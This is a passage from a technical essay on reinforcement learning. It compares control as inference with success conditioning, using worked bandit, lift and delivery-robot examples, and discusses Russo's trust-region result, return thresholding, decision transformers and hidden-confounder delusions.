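Defenders can reply that the device's inventors didn't design it to do what these critics expect. Control as inference began with problems in which the engineer knows the system. If the dynamics and rewards are known, the agent has no uncertainty about which action is best, apart from the difficulty of working it out, so the posterior omits no such uncertainty. Rawat's description of the method as computation rather than statistical inference fits this defence.

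The defence works for the lift with known odds and for the original two-action example. But knowing the dynamics isn't enough. The bandit has only one state, so its dynamics are trivial, yet the agent still doesn't know what reward action 2 gives. The defence also doesn't cover the use of the same formulas in reinforcement learning, where the agent normally starts without knowing the environment. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* also observes that these formulations maximise expected utility and have no explicit drive to reduce uncertainty.

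A better version of the defence makes the agent's knowledge part of the state. The bandit then has three states: the agent hasn't tried action 2, knows that it pays +2, or knows that it pays −2. The dynamics are known, since trying action 2 for the first time leads to each of the other two states with probability 0.5. Fixed-dynamics inference can now account for the value of information, because a good result leads to a state with higher future rewards. With ten rounds to play and α = 0.2, the agent tries action 2 in the first round with probability 0.76, compared with 0.0008 in the version that uses only expected rewards.

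So conditioning on O = 1 can account for what the agent could learn. But the designer has to put the credences into the model beforehand, and the number of possible states of knowledge grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. This is why researchers use approximations such as Thompson sampling and K-learning. Even in the bandit, where the full calculation is easy, the 0.76 is the probability of trying action 2, while the agent's credence that it is the best action is still 0.5.

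## Cases where success is really observed

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 solutions to one mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The model uses algebra in 600 solutions and gets 300 of them right. In the other 400 it tries out numbers and gets 100 right. Engineers then train the model to write solutions like the 400 correct ones.

The recorded result here could be either "success" or "failure", and it was "failure" 600 times. Anyone can count how often each approach succeeds. Both conditions for evidence hold, so this case suits the evidence view as well as any.

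### Imitating recorded successes

Success conditioning means imitating the actions taken in recorded attempts that succeeded. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Daniel Russo finds the method in several fields under different names. In STaR, a language model writes out its reasoning, and engineers fine-tune it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. According to Russo, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used the same strategy to stabilise reinforcement learning. In robotics, automatic detectors pick out the successful attempts.

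For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the dynamics are deterministic. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in successful answers. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result is the success-conditioned policy:

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q(s, a)}{V(s)}.$$

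Here π₀ is the behaviour policy, which produced the attempts. Q(s, a) is the chance of eventual success after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that π₀ takes there. The formula is Bayes' rule with π₀ as the action prior and Q as the likelihood. In the mathematics example, algebra has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.5, and V is 0.4, so the new probability of algebra is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75. Counting the records gives the same result, since 300 of the 400 correct solutions use algebra.

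Levine had to choose exp(r) as the likelihood of O = 1, whereas the 0.5 comes from the checker's records. If another thousand solutions gave a different figure, the engineers would have to correct the 0.5.

### What one round optimises

Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem, even though it doesn't explicitly search for a better policy. Trust-region methods maximise an estimate of how much a new policy will gain, while limiting how far it may move from the old one, because the estimate is reliable only near the old policy.

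The estimate uses the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which says how much better an action is than the old policy's average. The limit uses the chi-squared divergence, which at each state is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s) \left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2.$$

States count in proportion to how often successful attempts visit them. The data determine the size of the limit through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

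$$I(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s) \left(\frac{A(s, a)}{V(s)}\right)^2.$$

Action-influence is large when the old policy's random choices strongly affect the chance of success. It is zero if all the policy's actions are equally likely to succeed, or if the policy always takes the same action.

For each action, the proof compares the relative change in probability, π/π₀ − 1, with the relative advantage, A/V. The estimated gain is proportional to the average product of the two. If the average square of the relative change is capped, the average product is largest when the relative change is proportional to the relative advantage. By the formula for π₊, success conditioning makes them equal, which also brings the average square exactly to the cap.

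The same equality gives Russo's identity, which holds at every state:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\, A(s, a)}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = I(s).$$

The left side is the relative improvement from using the new policy for one step. Suppose the two actions in the running example really succeed with probabilities 1 and 0.368. One round raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.731 and the success rate from 0.684 to 0.830, a relative improvement of 21.4 per cent. The chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are both 0.214.

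None of these quantities can be negative, so an agent that uses π₊ for one step and then returns to π₀ succeeds at least as often as one that always uses π₀. The same holds for two steps, three steps, and so on. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate.

The chi-squared limit restricts how much the update can raise the probability of rare actions. If the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 attempts, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets its probability rise to about 1 per cent. A limit of 1 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old would let it rise to about 15.5 per cent.

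### Two nearly equal arms

This caution can leave the policy almost unchanged. In Russo's example, a bandit has two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the behaviour policy chooses each half the time. Among the successes, the better arm appears 50.5 per cent of the time. Imitating them raises the success rate from 0.5 to

$$0.495 \times 0.495 + 0.505 \times 0.505 = 0.50005.$$

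Always choosing the better arm would give 0.505. One round closes only 1 per cent of the gap, even though with enough records it would be clear which arm is better.

Russo points out that engineers can detect this failure without making new attempts. They can estimate the relative improvement from how much the policy changed at the states visited in successful attempts. In the bandit, the estimate is 0.0001.

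The guarantee applies to exact probabilities, which a finite sample only approximates. If 1,000 attempts produce 500 successes, the better arm's share of them should rise by half a point, but the standard deviation of that share is about 2.2 percentage points. In about 40 per cent of such samples, the worse arm will have more of the successes, and a model that imitates them will get slightly worse.

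### Repeating the rounds

Engineers can use the new policy to make fresh attempts and then imitate the successes again. In the bandit, each exact round multiplies the odds on the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or 1.0202. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 therefore takes log 99 / log 1.0202 ≈ 230 rounds.

If p(a) is an arm's chance of success, then after k rounds

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, p(a)^k = \pi_0(a) \exp(k \log p(a)).$$

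This is control as inference with reward log p and temperature 1/k. The exponentiated reward is literally the chance of success p, and the inverse temperature is the number of rounds k. In the running example, a reward of −1 corresponds to a success chance of 0.368, so one round gives the earlier policy for α = 1 and ten rounds give the earlier policy for α = 0.1.

The expression p(a)^k is also the chance that k independent attempts with the same arm all succeed. One could choose an arm at random, try it 230 times, and keep the record only if every attempt succeeded. The arm in such a record would be the better one 99 per cent of the time, but the chance of getting such a record is about 3 in 10⁶⁹. Repeated rounds reach the same policy using records that people can collect.

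*Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* also repeats its update, using each policy as the prior for the next, but it assumes success instead of observing it. In a one-step problem, the weights after k rounds are exp(−k × cost), so the inverse temperature is again the number of rounds.

Russo describes exact control as inference as closely related in spirit to success conditioning, with two differences. First, success conditioning uses a definite final event, while control as inference weights trajectories by exponentiated reward, usually with an adjustable temperature. Second, practical versions of control as inference go on to solve a regularised control problem, whereas success conditioning specifies a single update by Bayes' rule. In the bandit, the first difference disappears, because weighting by exp(k log p) is the same as conditioning on k successes. This works only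 when the reward is the logarithm of a real success rate, which a reward of −3 for a three-minute trip is not.

The formula for k rounds also holds only if the success rates stay fixed. In a task with several steps they can change, because later choices improve too. In the earlier corridor example, choosing doors at random succeeds with probability 0.5 on the left and 0.6 on the right, so the first round lowers the probability of going left to 0.455. But the robot also learns in that round which left door to use, so going left always succeeds on the next set of attempts, and the second round raises the probability of going left to 0.581. Squaring the original success rates would have given 0.410.

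Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, study the same update for positive rewards and re-evaluate Q in every round. They prove that the policy's value at a state strictly improves whenever Q varies among the actions the policy takes there, and that repeated rounds converge to optimal performance. The proof assumes exact updates, without neural network approximation. It also assumes a starting policy that can reach the good actions, because the update cannot restore an action whose probability is zero.

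Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, obtain the effect of an exponent without repeating the rounds. They train one network to imitate all actions, with or without a label saying whether each action was good. When the network chooses an action, they combine its two outputs to get

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, p(o = 1 \mid s, a)^w,$$

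where o = 1 is the label for a good action. If o were observed success, w = 230 would reproduce the 230 rounds in the bandit at once. It would also magnify errors. If a small sample had reversed the two success rates, the worse arm would get 99 per cent, whereas fresh attempts between rounds could reveal the mistake.

In the simplest version used by Frans and colleagues, o is 1 when the estimated advantage is at least zero. Its likelihood is then 0 or 1, so raising it to any positive power w leaves it unchanged. They found that increasing w could still improve performance, so the benefit here must come from how the trained network behaves rather than from the exact formula.

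### Luck and the definition of success

An attempt may succeed partly because of good actions and partly because of luck. Russo stresses that a policy can copy the actions but can't re-create the luck. This problem doesn't arise when the dynamics are deterministic, as when a language model adds tokens to a text.

When rewards take many values, someone has to decide what counts as success. Russo's rule is to rescale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, then mark the attempt as a success with probability equal to the rescaled reward. This turns the decision analysts' rescaled value into an event that can be logged. Maximising the chance of this event also maximises the expected reward.

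Many engineers instead use return thresholding, which counts an attempt as a success if its total reward exceeds some level. The earlier lift example shows how much the choice of level can matter. The ramp takes 3 minutes, and the lift takes no time on one trip in ten and 5 minutes otherwise. The robot starts by choosing each half the time, so its average trip takes 3.75 minutes.

| What counts as success | Success rate of ramp | Success rate of lift | Probability of lift after one round | Average trip in minutes |
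|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the rescaled reward | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 3.30 |
| 3 minutes or less | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.14 |
| Less than 3 minutes | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.50 |

The second rule saves more time than the faithful one because it separates the two routes more sharply. The third rewards only luck and makes the average trip longer than it was at the start. Its successes are all real, but they don't measure the average time, which is what the engineer wants to reduce.

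Russo's formula covers both effects. The gain under a substitute rule, divided by the gain under the faithful one, equals the square root of the ratio of their action-influences, multiplied by the correlation between their advantages. For the second rule this is 1.36 × 1, so it saves 0.61 minutes, compared with 0.45 under the faithful rule. For the third it is 1.67 × (−1), so that rule adds 0.75 minutes.

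He finds the same pattern in a bandit with 100 arms. One arm reliably pays about 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds favour the reliable arm and beat the faithful rule. Thresholds above a certain level favour volatile arms and make the policy worse.

Comparing attempts with one another can also favour luck. *Follow the Winners* trains language models on the best attempts in randomly drawn batches, and replaces O with an observed ranking. According to its analysis, this rule is risk-seeking to a limited degree, which depends on how strict the selection is. Suppose the robot imitates only the fastest trip in each batch. In batches of two, 30 per cent of the winning trips use the lift. Batches of 20 usually include a trip with a lucky lift, so the share rises to 64 per cent.

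### Requesting a result in advance

Return-conditioned policies learn from every attempt, good or bad. During training, the model receives each action together with its return, the total reward that followed. When the model later has to act, no return exists yet, so an engineer enters the one she wants in place of a measured one.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained such a model on recorded play from 41 Atari games, ranging from beginner to expert level. Their model also predicts which returns are likely from the present position. To choose a target, they add a binary variable, "expert", with likelihood proportional to

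$$\exp\left(\kappa\, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right),$$

where R is the return and κ is 10. The model draws a target from its predictions weighted by this factor, then chooses an action to match. Suppose it expects the highest return with probability 0.01 and a return halfway up the scale otherwise. The weighting multiplies the odds on the highest return by exp(5), or 148, so the model aims for it 60 per cent of the time.

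The model therefore trains on real returns, but its play is guided by an unobserved variable with an exponential likelihood. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) replaces this assumed likelihood with one derived from data separately for each game.

A recent robot system combines observed and assigned labels. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) records whether each attempt at a task such as folding laundry or making espresso succeeded. These records are used to train a second model that predicts how many steps remain until success, and its predictions are used to estimate the advantage of each action. During training, the robot's model receives the text "Advantage: positive" if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot works, the text is always "Advantage: positive". On some of the hardest tasks, the full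 method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

The original success labels are evidence, and the advantages are estimates based on them. But when a person takes over to correct the robot, Amin and colleagues label that person's actions positive whatever the estimated advantage. They justify this by assuming that experts always give good corrections. When the robot is about to act, "Advantage: positive" works as an instruction, as O = 1 does in a planner, because the action's outcome hasn't been observed yet.

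### A hidden condition

A model learned from real successes can also be wrong if the records omit something that affected both the action and the result. Suppose people steer a delivery robot by remote control. The ground is dry on half the days, and 80 per cent of deliveries succeed on those days. On wet days the robot often slips, and only 20 per cent succeed. The operators open the robot's cover on 90 per cent of dry trips and 10 per cent of wet ones. The cover has no effect on success, and the log doesn't record the weather.

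| | Share of all trips | Share that succeed | Successful trips per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, cover open | 0.45 | 0.8 | 360 |
| Dry, cover closed | 0.05 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Wet, cover open | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Wet, cover closed | 0.45 | 0.2 | 90 |

Of the 500 successful trips, 370 (74 per cent) had an open cover. A robot that imitates them without knowing the weather will open its cover on 74 per cent of its trips and still succeed on half of them.

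The identity would predict a relative improvement of 23 per cent, because the policy has changed by that much in chi-squared divergence. Russo's theorem still holds, because it requires the state to include whatever the behaviour policy used. If the log recorded the weather, it would show the cover open in 90 per cent of successful dry trips and 10 per cent of successful wet ones, the same rates as in all dry and all wet trips, so conditioning on success would leave the policy unchanged.

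When the robot makes its own attempts, it chooses the cover's position without knowing the weather, so the false connection disappears from the new data. After another round, the robot leaves the cover open on 74 per cent of trips. The new data stop the habit from growing but don't remove it.

When there is a hidden condition, imitating successful trips can also lower the success rate. If an open cover reduced the chance of success by 5 percentage points in any weather, it would still appear in 73 per cent of successful trips. Imitating those trips would lower the overall success rate from 47.5 to 46.4 per cent.

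Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse a related mistake in models that learn from sequences of actions and observations. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's behaviour, but not told where the prize is, chooses a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability one to finding the prize in that box, although the true probability is one half.

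Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. They propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about their usual causes. The model can still learn from what happens afterwards. They illustrate the difference with a five-armed bandit, where an expert chooses the best arm 60 per cent of the time. Over 20 rounds, a model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. A model that treated them as interventions mostly chose the best arm by the end of all three.

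They add that requesting a result can create the same delusion. If an engineer enters "success" before a delivery, conditioning on it raises the robot's probability of dry ground from 0.5 to 0.8. If the robot then opens its cover and counts this action as evidence too, the probability rises to 0.97. A robot that sets its speed by this number will drive too fast on wet days.

Ortega and colleagues train a model to avoid the delusion by letting it act and asking an expert what she would have done in the same situation. Recordings don't include her answer once the model departs from them, so Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn such a policy from recordings when something important is hidden. The corrections that Amin and colleagues collect are similar, since a person takes over in situations the robot has reached. But labelling every correction as good doesn't give the robot the information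 the person could see.

### From records to a policy

Observed success is evidence about past attempts, and imitating the successful ones is a further choice. Even with nothing hidden, the same records can support different policies. An engineer who has measured success rates of 0.495 and 0.505 for the two arms can imitate the successes and choose the better arm 50.5 per cent of the time, or she can choose it every time. A tester who wants to find out why attempts fail could use the same records to choose the worse arm.
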